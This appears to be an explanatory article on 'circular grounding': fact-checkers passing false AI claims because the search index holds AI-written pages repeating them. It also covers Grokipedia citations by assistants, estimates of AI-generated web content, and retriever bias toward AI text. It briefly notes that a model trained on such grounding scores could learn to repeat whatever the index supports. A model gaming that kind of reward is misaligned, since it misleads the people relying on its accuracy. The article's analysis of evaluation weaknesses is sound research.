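# AI-generated text in retrieval corpora and the risk of circular grounding

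## How claims are checked against retrieved sources, and how the check can become circular

A large language model (LLM) writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, using patterns learned from a very large body of existing writing. Its answers read equally smoothly whether they are right or wrong, so developers want an outside check. The usual one, called a grounding check, is to search for documents and test whether they support what the model wrote. It works to the extent that whoever wrote the documents had their own access to the facts. People now publish a great deal of AI-generated text (text worded by a language model), and search engines index it along with everything else. A grounding check that finds such a page may be comparing a model's claim with an earlier copy of the same mistake. In circular grounding, the source that supports a model's claim derives from the same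 model, or from another model that shares its error.

### Retrieval and retrieval-augmented generation

A retrieval corpus is the collection of documents that a system searches, such as a company's files, an encyclopedia or the indexed web. The retriever scores these documents against a query and returns the highest-scoring ones. BM25, a keyword formula from the 1990s, raises a document's score for each query word it contains, counts rare words more heavily, and adjusts for the document's length. Embedding-based (or "dense") retrieval uses a neural network to turn the query and every document into long lists of numbers, then ranks the documents by how close their numbers are to the query's, so a page about "physicians" can match a question about "doctors".

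In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model first receives the retrieved documents and then answers the question. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spiral of Silence*, write this as two functions in series. The retriever $R$ takes the query $q$ and the corpus $D$ and picks out a few documents. The generator $G$ takes those documents, the query, a prompt $p$ and the model's own stored knowledge $K$, and produces the answer $s$:

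$$s = G(p, q, R(q, D), K)$$

Because of $K$, an answer can rest on the model's memory even when the model has been given the right documents. The expression also has no term for who wrote a document. An operator can store authorship alongside the text, but neither BM25 nor a plain embedding score uses it.

### The steps of a grounding check

One widely used search-based checker is SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), published by Jerry Wei and colleagues in 2024. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe its procedure in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. An LLM splits an answer into atomic facts, each containing one piece of information. It rewrites each fact to make sense on its own, for example by naming the film instead of saying "the film", and drops facts irrelevant to the question. For each remaining fact, it writes a Google query and reads the results,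 repeating this five times by default, then decides whether the results support the fact. When Zhao and colleagues ran SAFE on 786 facts from machine-written biographies, its verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators in 84.48% of cases. Checking each answer took about 29 minutes and cost about 49 cents.

Later checkers need less computation but follow much the same sequence of steps. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *VeriFastScore* that VeriScore, a 2024 relative of SAFE that skips opinions, advice and other unverifiable statements, extracts 23 claims from an average answer of 14 sentences. The full check takes 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 Google searches and 23 more model calls to judge the results, or about 100 seconds in all. Their own system extracts and judges claims in a single pass over the answer and a set of search snippets.

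The verdicts then become a score. If an answer contains $|C|$ claims and the evidence supports $S$ of them, its precision is $S/|C|$. An answer with one safe claim would do perfectly on that measure alone, so Rajendhran and colleagues add a recall term that compares $|C|$ with the median number of claims across model answers, here $m$, and take the harmonic mean:

$$P = \frac{S}{|C|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \min\left(1, \frac{|C|}{m}\right), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot P \cdot \text{recall}}{P + \text{recall}}$$

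In a hypothetical example, an answer makes 23 claims, 20 of them supported, and the median is 25. Precision is then 0.87, recall 0.92 and the score 0.89. If a search engine indexes a new page that repeats one of the three unsupported claims, the number of supported claims rises to 21 and the score to 0.92, although the answer is no more accurate. This would matter beyond evaluation, because Rajendhran and colleagues also have in mind using such scores as a reward in training, though they consider their own system still rather slow for that. A model trained this way could learn to repeat whatever the index happens to support.

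The basic design is still in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main metric, with GPT-5 now doing the extraction and judging. In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) still treat "decompose, retrieve, verify" as the standard pipeline that a new method has to improve on.

AI developers check their own models' claims against retrieved sources. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) prints the full prompts for a grader built on o3, an earlier OpenAI model. One run of o3 lists the factual claims in an answer. Further runs receive the claims in batches of ten, along with the original question and answer, and search the web up to three times per claim. They label each claim "true", "false" or "unsure" and list web addresses, snippets and summaries as evidence. Using this procedure, OpenAI reports error rates between 0.6% and 5.7% of claims for five models with browsing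 switched on. The prompts don't instruct o3 to consider who wrote a page, how the writer knew, or whether two pages go back to one origin, though a capable model may well do so unprompted. But o3 was also one of the five models tested, so in that case it judged its own claims against pages it had picked.

### Supported and true

A grounding check can show, at best, that a retrieved passage contains or implies a claim, not that the claim is true. Labels such as OpenAI's "true" and "false" make this difference easy to forget. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses separate prompts to judge whether a source entails, contradicts or is neutral towards a piece of an answer, and to rate a claim's correctness from 1 to 5. *DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that search the web, also measures both, but it treats the pages an answer cites as some of the key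 sources for deciding whether the answer's claims are correct, so a false statement on one cited page can raise both scores.

The validation figures don't resolve this problem either. The annotators whose verdicts SAFE matched 84% of the time had full access to the internet. That is a sensible way to run such a study, but it means the annotators and SAFE consulted the same web, so a false claim repeated on several pages could mislead both.

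The false support rate, the measure that comes closest to the problem, has a similar gap. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) defines it as the share of claims with the reference label "unsupported" that a checker nonetheless passes. On FaStFact-Bench, a benchmark with human labels, it reports rates of 65.6% for SAFE, 36.3% for VeriFastScore, and 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 working from memory without search. These rates are high even though nobody had planted anything in the corpus. Yet the measure could miss a circular error. If web pages support a false claim, annotators who rely on the web may label it supported, and a checker that passes it is then counted as correct.

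### One false claim, followed round the loop

In an invented example, a small-town museum opened in 1934. Someone asks a language model about the town, and the answer gives the year as 1943. A writer publishes the answer nearly unchanged as a local history article, without noting where the date came from, and a search engine indexes the article.

Months later, another user asks an assistant about the museum and again gets 1943. A grounding check extracts the claim "The museum opened in 1943" and searches for evidence. VeriScore uses the claim itself as the search query, which slightly favors pages with the same date, because under BM25 a page scores higher for containing "1943" but not for containing "1934". The search returns the article, the verifier finds the sentence in it, and the claim passes.

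The retriever returned a relevant page and the verifier read it correctly, but the process lost the date's provenance, meaning the record of who or what wrote the text and which sources it drew on.

Whether the check becomes circular depends on what else the corpus contains. If the museum's own website gives 1934 and the search finds it, the checker has conflicting evidence. Wang and colleagues map unresolved conflicts to "not enough information", so the claim would not pass, whereas Rajendhran and colleagues found that mixed search results made their system's verdicts flip. The risk is therefore greatest for obscure claims, because a single article may be the only source, and models plausibly also get these claims wrong most often. The size of the problem in practice depends on how many of the pages that assistants cite are AI-generated, which researchers have only recently begun to measure.

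### Three degrees of circularity

The check is least reliable when a model uses a self-authored reference, which is a retrieved document that the same model generated from its own earlier answer. Reading it is close to asking the model the same question twice. This catches some errors, because a model that is guessing will often guess differently the second time, but an error that the model makes consistently will also be in the document.

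EAVer, the checker that Zheng and colleagues propose, can remove documents from this loop entirely. It sorts claims into groups and assigns each claim a confidence level. If every claim in a group rates "high", the model judges the group directly, without a search. This reduces the average to about 3 searches per answer, compared with 107 for SAFE. EAVer's best version still had the lowest false support rate on FaStFact-Bench (35.9%), so the shortcut does not seem to hurt in general. But when the model skips the search, it does not check any false claims it rated "high" against a source, and the benchmark does not isolate those claims.

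A page by a different model gives more protection, because the other model might have got the date right. That protection fails when both models give the same false answer, and models that learned from much the same web text have an obvious reason to do so. The page's value as evidence therefore depends on how often the two models make the same error. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, had the small model GPT-5-nano write articles and answers and the larger GPT-5-mini judge them, to reduce the risk of a model favouring its own output. The larger model is probably a better judge, but it is hardly independent of a smaller model from the same family. Their judge also had human-validated reference answers to compare against, which a checker on the live web lacks.

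Circular support is hardest to spot when a person takes a claim from a model and writes it up herself. Suppose the local-history writer gets the date from a chatbot but writes the article in her own words. A detector (a classifier that estimates from the wording whether a text is AI-generated) then has no AI-generated wording to find, even though the claim came from a model. Her article is real evidence if she checked the date in the town archive before publishing. Otherwise it adds no support, and it may look the same either way. Conversely, an AI-generated page that accurately summarises the museum's founding records is a good second-hand source for 1934. Whether support is circular depends on where the claim came from, and the wording is only a rough guide to that.

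### Circular reporting on Wikipedia

Loops like this existed well before language models, and the usual term for them is circular reporting. In July 2008 an American student, Dylan Breves, edited the Wikipedia article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that the animal is also known as the Brazilian aardvark, a name he had made up. According to Eric Randall's 2014 account in *The New Yorker*, the name later appeared in the *Independent*, the *Daily Mail* and a book from the University of Chicago, and the Wikipedia article came to cite a 2010 piece in the *Telegraph* as evidence for it. This is the third degree with an encyclopedia in the model's place, since the later writers were human and presumably sincere. The name was easier to trace than a chatbot's invention would be, because Wikipedia's public edit history allows anyone to date it to a single change by a single user. A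 chatbot's answer to one person usually leaves no public record, so whoever finds the 1943 article can't trace it back in the same way.

### How this differs from model collapse

Circular grounding is related to model collapse, which occurs in training. Ilia Shumailov and co-workers reported in *Nature* in 2024 that a model degrades when it learns from the output of earlier models. Circular grounding can occur without any training. In their main simulation, Chen and colleagues kept their language models fixed and changed only the documents in the index. Yu and colleagues also treat the retrieval problem as a separate kind of failure.

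Circular grounding can also cause errors sooner than model collapse. One wrong article has little effect among the billions of pages in a training set, but it can be enough for a grounding check to pass a false claim as soon as a search engine indexes it. Once someone notices the error, it is easier to fix on the retrieval side, because an operator can delete the page from the index and the next search will not find it. Removing a false claim from a trained model is much harder. The same article may end up in both the index and the next training set, so each problem can worsen the other. But keeping all AI-generated text out of the training data would deal with model collapse and leave the grounding check as exposed as before.

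## What AI assistants cite: Grokipedia and the measured share of AI-generated sources

Someone who follows a link from an AI assistant's answer usually can't tell whether a person or a language model wrote the page. Grokipedia is an exception. Elon Musk's company xAI launched the online encyclopedia in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, and xAI's chatbot, Grok, writes and edits the articles. When ChatGPT cites a Grokipedia page, readers can tell that it is relying on text from another company's model.

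Grokipedia opened with 885,279 articles (Fortune, 2025), many of which began as Wikipedia articles. According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Musk said his team had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's top million articles and "add, modify and delete". PolitiFact found that where an article departed from Wikipedia, the new wording lacked supporting references or introduced misleading or opinionated claims. A citation to Grokipedia can therefore lead to a sentence that Wikipedia's volunteers wrote and sourced or, more worryingly, to one that Grok added.

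Ryan Law of Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing data, compared 10,000 Wikipedia articles with the Grokipedia articles on the same subjects (*Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, 2026). The average similarity was 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match, against about 0.62 for mismatched pairs. The measure compares general meaning, so one wrong date would barely change an article's score.

### The Guardian's tests

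In January 2026 the Guardian asked GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest model, a series of questions, and the model cited Grokipedia nine times. *When AI cites AI! ChatGPT starts citing Elon Musk’s Grokipedia for answers* (Divya, 2026) lists the topics as Iran's political structure, the ownership of Iran's Mostazafan foundation, and the British historian Sir Richard Evans. ChatGPT also repeated Grokipedia's claims about the Iranian government's links to the telecoms firm MTN-Irancell, which were stronger than Wikipedia's.

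A stronger claim may still be true, but the answer about Evans is harder to defend. ChatGPT repeated information that the Guardian had already debunked about his role as an expert witness in the libel trial involving the Holocaust denier David Irving. The case is much like the invented museum date, except that another company's model generated the page.

GPT-5.2 did not cite Grokipedia on some better-known controversies. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* mentions a question about media bias against Donald Trump, and Free Press Journal's *Is Wikipedia's End Near?* adds the January 6 insurrection and HIV/AIDS. The Free Press Journal suggests that the model cites Grokipedia mainly when it has few other sources. This is plausible, and it would be a problem for grounding checks, which are weakest on obscure claims. But nine citations, in answers to questions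 that journalists picked, are not enough to estimate how often this happens.

### How often assistants cite Grokipedia

The following week The Verge published counts on a much larger scale, again from Ahrefs. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations, raising accuracy concerns* reports that across 13.6 million prompts, more than 263,000 ChatGPT responses (about 1.9%) referred to Grokipedia, while about 2.9 million (21%) referred to English-language Wikipedia. The Grokipedia citations covered roughly 95,000 separate pages, so a few popular articles don't account for the total.

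The counts for other assistants were far lower: about 8,600 answers from Google's Gemini, 7,700 from Microsoft's Copilot, 567 from AI Overviews (the summaries that Google places above its search results) and two from the search engine Perplexity. We can't calculate rates from these counts without knowing how many prompts each assistant received. In beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*, an extract from an article in The Verge, Jim Yu of the analytics firm BrightEdge says that prominence differs too, with ChatGPT often listing Grokipedia among its first sources and AI Overviews typically showing it alongside several others.

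Another marketing firm, Profound, put Grokipedia at 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations. Part of the gap arises because the 1.9% figure is a share of answers, and one answer contains many citations. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, counted an average of 14.7 sources per ChatGPT answer. If each of the 263,000 responses cited Grokipedia once among that many sources, its share of citations would be about 0.13%, still several times Profound's figure. The two firms presumably used different prompts, and neither set necessarily resembles what people ask.

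In March 2026, Law published a newer Ahrefs count covering several assistants, with 356,200 citations for Grokipedia and 24.9 million for Wikipedia. The ratio is 70 to 1, compared with 11 to 1 in the January figures for ChatGPT. The difference doesn't show that Grokipedia was losing ground, because most of Wikipedia's citations in the March count come from Google's AI Overviews and its conversational search, AI Mode, and AI Overviews rarely cites Grokipedia. Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) still quoted the March figures in October.

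Law also estimates that Wikipedia gets 1,615 times as many visits from search engines as Grokipedia does. Relative to those visits, assistants cite Grokipedia about 23 times as often as Wikipedia. If these estimates are right, much of Grokipedia's influence may reach people through assistants, without their ever opening its articles. Search visits are only part of a site's readership, though, and Lawfare reports that Grokipedia's own counters show over 4.7 million views for its article on the Beatles.

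OpenAI told the Guardian, as Engadget reports, that its web search draws on a "broad range of publicly available sources and viewpoints" and filters out links associated with severe harms. It told The Verge that citations let users assess the sources for themselves. Neither reply helps much with a case like Evans's. The filter isn't meant to catch a wrong detail in a biography, and a user who clicks the link will find the same detail stated just as confidently. To catch the error, she would have to find a second source and know that it didn't get the detail from the first.

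### What the articles get right and wrong

In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Bill Adair (2026), who founded PolitiFact and teaches journalism at Duke University, reviews two Grokipedia articles about himself. One merges him with a baseball player and manager of the same name who died in 2002, and describes a single man who played in the minor leagues and later won a Pulitzer Prize. The other is only about him, and he counted 32 errors in its 5,600 words. Both articles were labeled "fact-checked by Grok".

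Adair classed only seven of the 32 errors as hallucinations, where Grok seemed to have made up a detail. The merged biography shows how an article can also be wrong without inventing anything. The statement that Bill Adair hit 20 home runs for the Montgomery Rebels may be true of the ballplayer, and a grounding check could find a sound, human-written source for it, but the article confuses him with another Bill Adair.

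He also writes that Grok is good at picking up details from obscure websites and can add context and balance that Wikipedia lacks. Wikipedia's 700-word article about him has no errors, but it dwells on trivial events and contains no criticism of his work. A checker could use the details Grok finds if it treated the Grokipedia article as a lead and opened the pages it cites. Law counted an average of 68 external links in the reference section of a Grokipedia article, compared with 40 for Wikipedia. But Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* reports that 6.0% of Grokipedia's citations go to sites that Wikipedia's editors rate as generally unreliable or worse, twice the share on English Wikipedia.

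Two articles about one man are a small sample, and someone reading about himself will notice small errors that other readers would not care about. The site's maintenance is a more general concern. Adair cites research by Renée DiResta and Ronald Robertson which found that Grokipedia stopped updating in the spring of 2026, and he says updates resumed only in late September. During those months, an assistant could have kept citing an error that a reader had already reported.

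### Graphite's estimate for ChatGPT's sources

Even by Ahrefs' count, about 98% of ChatGPT's responses did not mention Grokipedia. Unlabeled AI-generated pages probably make up a much larger part of what assistants cite. The quantity of interest is the citation share, the fraction of cited documents that are AI-generated.

Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, give the highest estimate. They classed 38.9% of ChatGPT's references as AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. They put questions to ChatGPT from logged-in accounts, extracted the main text of each page it cited, and ran the text through GPTZero, a commercial detector. The estimate was a by-product of collecting real references as the starting point for simulations of models that retrieve their own articles.

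The measured share of AI-generated sources depends heavily on which questions are asked. Of the 1,002 questions in Druck and Smith's ChatGPT datasets, 843 ask for a comparison of products, businesses, places or other named things, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco. Druck and Smith say that marketers target such prompts, so companies have a direct incentive to mass-produce pages that answer them. The other 159 are general advice questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding. The AI-generated share rose from 41.1% in January to 45.8% in June for the comparison questions, and from 20.6% to 27.5% for the advice questions.

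The overall figures imply that comparison questions supplied about nine in ten of the January references and more than eight in ten of the June references. If each question type had supplied half the references, the June estimate would have been about 37%. Druck and Smith also left out factual questions, because they were simulating the loss of variety and factual questions have one correct answer. But grounding checks are most useful for factual questions, so 42.7% is not an estimate of what a fact-checking system would encounter.

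GPTZero sorts texts into "Human", "AI" and "Mixed", and Druck and Smith counted "Mixed" as AI-generated, so their figures include pages where a person wrote part of the text or edited an AI draft. In their firm's separate study of web articles, GPTZero labeled 6.4% as Mixed. If the same proportion held among ChatGPT's references, excluding those pages would lower the June figure to about 36%. The published 95% intervals extend about one percentage point either way, but they reflect only the number of pages sampled, not detector errors or the choice of questions.

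Druck and Smith work for Graphite, a marketing agency that helps companies appear in search results and AI answers, so the firm has a commercial interest in the subject. So does GPTZero, whose *How Much of the Web is Being Written by AI?* describes the web-article study as a partnership. Those interests are no reason to dismiss the numbers, but Graphite's own publications are hard to reconcile. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* says, based on a separate study, that AI-generated articles largely do not appear in Google and ChatGPT. Particle.news' *Study Finds AI-Written Articles Now Roughly Equal Human Output Online* gives Graphite's 2025 figure for chatbot citations as 82% human-written. A rise in the AI-generated share from 18% to 39% within months would be remarkable, and most of the difference is probably due to different questions and a different detector.

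### An independent audit of four assistants

Allaham and Diakopoulos, of Northwestern University, asked different questions and got a much lower figure for ChatGPT. They took 712 English-language queries on politics, health and the environment from two collections of questions that people had put to AI search tools. They entered each query into the public interfaces of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and gathered 26,266 distinct sources. They extracted text from 19,154 of them, and the detector Pangram classed about 16% of these as AI-generated.

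The share of cited sources flagged as AI-generated varied widely by assistant, at 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The ChatGPT figure is probably somewhat low because it is 765 flagged pages out of all 10,453 sources that ChatGPT cited, including those whose text the researchers could not extract. If they could extract text from 73% of ChatGPT's sources, the same rate as for the whole sample, the share among readable pages would be about 10%.

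That is still a quarter of Graphite's estimate. The type of question can't fully explain the gap, because Graphite's advice questions alone gave 20.6% in January. But those questions come from marketing keyword lists, and the two studies also used different detectors and treated partly AI-written text differently. Allaham and Diakopoulos left out pages that Pangram rated only "Possibly AI", and they regard their result as a lower bound. Their audit is the better guide for factual questions on public issues, while Graphite's figures are more useful for questions about shopping and rankings.

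Grokipedia is not typical of the AI-generated sources in the audit. The flagged pages came from 1,754 different websites, two-thirds of which contributed only one page each. The 25 sites that the assistants cited most often supplied only 2.9% of the AI-generated sources. The researchers checked 200 flagged pages by hand and found none that disclosed the use of AI. An assistant could exclude Grokipedia with a single rule, but blocking a short list of sites would not remove the rest. One of the few prominent sites was factually.co, a self-described "AI-powered research tool" with 28 flagged pages. An assistant that cites it to check a claim may be relying on another AI system's check of the same claim.

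### Errors and origins behind the counts

Neither Graphite nor the Northwestern audit tested whether the cited pages were accurate, so their counts of AI-generated sources don't measure errors. Some of the pages the audit flagged came from PubMed Central, the US government's archive of biomedical papers, where a researcher may have used a model to polish the English of a sound study.

Some evidence on accuracy comes from newspapers. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) applied Pangram to 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 and classed about 9% as partly or fully AI-generated. The flagged articles were 8.2 times as likely as the others to contain hallucinated claims. Such claims could still be rare in the flagged articles, and the pages that assistants cite may be more or less accurate than the average local news story.

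The counts also don't show where a page's claims came from. The detectors in these studies estimate whether a model wrote a text, but not which one, so a flagged page that ChatGPT cites could come from an OpenAI model or from a rival such as Claude or Gemini. Grokipedia's articles are known to come from Grok, but the origin of their claims is still uncertain. Suppose a Wikipedia article contains a wrong date, Grok copies it into Grokipedia, and ChatGPT learned the same date from Wikipedia in training. Grokipedia and ChatGPT's memory would then agree with Wikipedia without independently confirming the date, because both got it from there.

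### How much of the web is AI-generated

Assistants can cite only what their search systems find, so the citation share depends partly on the pool share, the fraction of AI-generated documents among all the candidates. Three groups have estimated a similar share for the web using Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Graphite averaged the verdicts of three detectors on a sample of 55,400 English-language articles. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) used the open version of Pangram to analyze 490,000 English-language pages of any kind. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied 5.1 million pages in many languages and used a statistical model to correct for the detectors' errors.

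| Source | What the estimate covers | AI-generated or AI-edited |
|---|---|---|
| Graphite | English-language articles published in the first quarter of 2026 | 49.9% |
| Pew Research Center | English-language pages online in July 2026 and dated after ChatGPT's launch | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages online in August 2026 | 24% |
| Pew Research Center | All English-language pages online in July 2026 | 10% |

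Much of the spread comes from what each group counted. Graphite's figure covers only new articles, while the web as a whole still contains decades of older pages. Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* compares Pew's two figures, which show how much a page's age matters within a single sample. The trends differ for a similar reason. Graphite finds that the share among new articles has been flat since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues find that the share among all pages has been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year. Both can be right, because the overall share keeps rising as long as AI-generated text is more common in new pages than in old ones.

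The gap between 10% and 24% is harder to explain. Both groups used open Pangram, and language can't account for the gap, since Visokay and colleagues found more AI-generated text on English-language pages than on others. But Pew reports the share of pages that the detector flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues also adjusted for pages it missed or wrongly flagged, and excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. Their estimate is more careful but depends more on modeling assumptions.

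Visokay and colleagues also ranked websites by PageRank, a score that is higher for sites with links from other well-linked sites. On the few hundred highest-ranked sites, which include Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI-generated text. The share was 27.5% on the lowest-ranked sites, such as those of small businesses and local organizations. This fits the Northwestern finding that AI-generated sources come mostly from sites that assistants rarely cite. It also suggests that a checker will encounter more AI-generated text on obscure subjects.

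Comparing the share of web pages that are AI-generated with the share of citations that are does not show whether ChatGPT favors or avoids such text, because the candidate pages for a question about restaurants or vaccines are far from a random sample of the web. If 24% of pages are AI-generated, the audit's figure of about 10% of ChatGPT's sources would suggest that it avoids AI-generated text, while Graphite's 42.7% would suggest that it favors it. To test whether search systems prefer AI-generated text, researchers need to give them human and AI-generated documents on the same subject and see which they rank higher.

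## Whether search systems rank AI-generated text above human text

A fair comparison requires an AI-generated passage and a human-written one that answer a query equally well, because a retriever should rank the better answer higher. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, built such pairs by having a language model rewrite human passages. They found that the neural retrievers they tested tended to rank the rewritten version higher, and they called this source bias. Later studies found the same bias in similar retrievers, but found no consistent bias, or a bias towards human text, in others.

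### The paired-rewrite design

Dai and colleagues used two existing collections. SciFact has 5,183 abstracts of scientific papers and 300 test queries. It was built for fact-checking, so searching it resembles a grounding check. NQ320K has 109,739 Wikipedia documents and 7,830 test questions. They gave each text to Llama 2, a model from Meta, with only an instruction to rewrite it. They then put both versions into one index, so search systems ranked every human document against its own paraphrase.

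Llama 2 rewrote the human texts without access to the queries, so it could not tailor the rewrites to them. Annotators who didn't know which version was which compared 50 pairs from each collection and found the two versions almost equally relevant. The sample was small and the annotators were the researchers and their colleagues, but the retrievers also performed about equally well on both versions when each was indexed separately. One retriever, Contriever, ranked a relevant document first for 54.0% of SciFact queries with the human texts and 55.7% with the rewrites.

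Simulations of growing corpora, such as the one by Chen and colleagues, lack this control. In these simulations, a model writes a passage to answer the query. The passage may state the answer at once, reuse the question's words and leave out everything else, so even a retriever with no source bias could rank it first. A rising share of AI-generated text in those rankings is therefore not, on its own, evidence of source bias. If AI-generated passages rank higher because they are more relevant, training a retriever to ignore style would not demote them.

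### How strong the preference was

The bias measure builds on a standard ranking score, NDCG@$k$ (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which gives credit for relevant documents among the first $k$ results and more credit for higher positions. At $k=1$ in these collections, it is simply the percentage of queries with a relevant document in first place. Dai and colleagues calculated the score twice from the same ranking, once counting only human documents as relevant and once counting only the rewrites, and took the difference relative to the average:

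$$\text{Relative } \Delta = \frac{M_{\text{human}} - M_{\text{AI}}}{\tfrac{1}{2}(M_{\text{human}} + M_{\text{AI}})} \times 100\%$$

A negative Relative Δ means that the AI-generated versions rank higher. On SciFact, the neural retriever ANCE put a relevant human abstract first for 46 queries (15.3%) and a relevant AI-generated rewrite first for 74 (24.7%). The difference of −9.4 points, divided by the average of 20.0, gives a Relative Δ of −47.0%.

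| Retriever | Type | SciFact, first result | NQ320K, first result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Keyword | +25.6% | +70.5% |
| BM25 | Keyword | +23.9% | +16.5% |
| ANCE | Neural | −47.0% | −26.9% |
| BERM | Neural | −37.0% | −51.8% |
| TAS-B | Neural | −45.3% | −7.1% |
| Contriever | Neural | −25.5% | −22.6% |

The gap is much smaller over the first five results, where the neural retrievers scored between −2.4% and −20.5%. Much of the bias is therefore in which of two near-identical documents ranks first, and a system that reads five results will often read both.

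Starting with keyword search does not avoid the problem, because many search systems then reorder the results with a neural model called a re-ranker. When Dai and colleagues applied the re-ranker monoT5 to BM25's top 100 results on SciFact, Relative Δ for the first result went from +23.9% to −67.3%.

BM25's preference for human text is also less reliable than the table suggests. It disappeared for the first result when ChatGPT did the rewriting. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite the queries as well as the documents. Keyword retrievers favored human documents for human queries and AI-generated documents for AI-written queries, because they favor whichever text uses words in the same proportions as the query. This may explain why BM25's preference varies. In checkers like SAFE, a language model writes the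 query, so keyword search may well favor AI-generated evidence.

### The first explanation and correction

Dai and colleagues suggested that neural retrievers find AI-generated text easier to match because they are built like the models that write it. Most start from a pretrained language model such as Google's BERT, which learned by filling in missing words. The researchers measured how predictable each text was to BERT, using log perplexity. For a text $d$ of $S$ tokens (words or pieces of words), this is

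$$\log \text{PPL}(d) = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \log P(d_s \mid \text{context})$$

Text with predictable words has low perplexity, and the rewrites had clearly lower perplexity than the originals. This fits the explanation, but any other consistent difference between the two versions could also account for the rankings.

Their correction changes how the retriever is trained. For each training query $q$, the retriever scores a relevant human document $d^H$ and its AI-generated rewrite $d^G$, and incurs a penalty whenever the rewrite scores higher:

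$$L = L_{\text{rank}} + \alpha \sum \max\{0,\ r(q, d^G) - r(q, d^H)\}$$

Here $L_{\text{rank}}$ is the usual training loss, $r$ is the relevance score, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. With $\alpha = 0.0005$, ANCE's Relative Δ on SciFact went from −47.0% to +14.9%. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it reached +134.7%, a far stronger bias than the original, but toward human text. The penalty falls to zero once the human version scores higher, so it does not limit a preference for human text. Accuracy on the human-only collection did not drop substantially, so the correction is usable, but an operator has to choose $\alpha$ carefully.

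### Does low perplexity cause higher scores?

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, tried to show that perplexity itself affects a document's score. They had Llama 2 rewrite documents at several settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks words. Lower temperatures produced more predictable text, which ANCE scored higher. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was stronger than −0.8 on all three collections. Since a model wrote every version, this is better evidence than a comparison of human and AI-generated text, although temperature changes word choice in other ways too.

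They then estimated the size of the effect with two-stage regression. The first stage predicts a document's perplexity from its source, human or AI, and the second predicts its relevance score from that predicted perplexity. With a single yes-or-no predictor in the first stage, the estimate reduces to a ratio of two differences in averages:

$$\hat{\beta}_2 = \frac{\bar{R}_{\text{AI}} - \bar{R}_{\text{human}}}{\bar{P}_{\text{AI}} - \bar{P}_{\text{human}}}$$

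$R$ is the relevance score and $P$ is the perplexity. The estimate is a causal effect only if a document's source influences its score solely through perplexity. If rewriting also makes vocabulary more specific, and retrievers give higher scores to specific vocabulary, the formula wrongly attributes the whole effect to perplexity. Even so, the estimate was negative and statistically significant in only 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and collection.

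Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, changes to a document's embedding that make its words easier to predict also raise its relevance score. If those conditions hold, a retriever built on a better language model would rank more accurately but also be more biased. One condition is that the link between the model's embeddings and its word predictions survives fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into a retriever. In practice, fine-tuning may well break that link.

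Their correction needs no retraining. It subtracts $\hat{\beta}_2 P$ from each score, and because $\hat{\beta}_2$ is usually negative, this moves less predictable documents up the ranking. They estimated the coefficient from 128 examples in one web-search collection. On that collection, the correction reduced TAS-B's bias over the top three results from −49.2% to −10.0%. On a collection of scientific papers, where TAS-B had almost no bias (−1.9%), the same correction created a preference for human text of +23.5%.

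The bias also varies with the model that rewrites the text. On SciFact, five of the six retrievers that Wang and colleagues tested were less biased toward GPT-4's rewrites than toward Llama 2's, and one of the five was slightly biased toward the human originals. Llama 2 and GPT-4 both date from 2023, so these results may not apply to AI-generated pages published now.

### Evidence that training data creates the bias

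All four neural retrievers in the 2023 experiment had been fine-tuned by their developers on MS MARCO, a large Microsoft collection of search queries with passages marked as relevant. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, therefore tested retrievers before and after that step. Before fine-tuning, Contriever favored human text, with a Relative Δ for the first result of +19.9% on SciFact and +17.7% on NQ320K. After fine-tuning, it favored AI-generated text, with figures of −25.5% and −22.6%.

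The results for their other retrievers are less consistent. Xion and Nejdl conclude that MS MARCO consistently shifts rankings towards AI-generated text, and seven of their eight combinations of retriever and collection ended up favoring it. But three of the eight had moved towards human text. E5, for example, went from −117.2% to −37.7% on SciFact. Some of the models they fine-tuned also became poor retrievers. One figure of −75.9% is based on relevant documents ranked first for about 9 queries in one version and 20 in the other. The Contriever comparison is much stronger evidence because it uses a standard published model.

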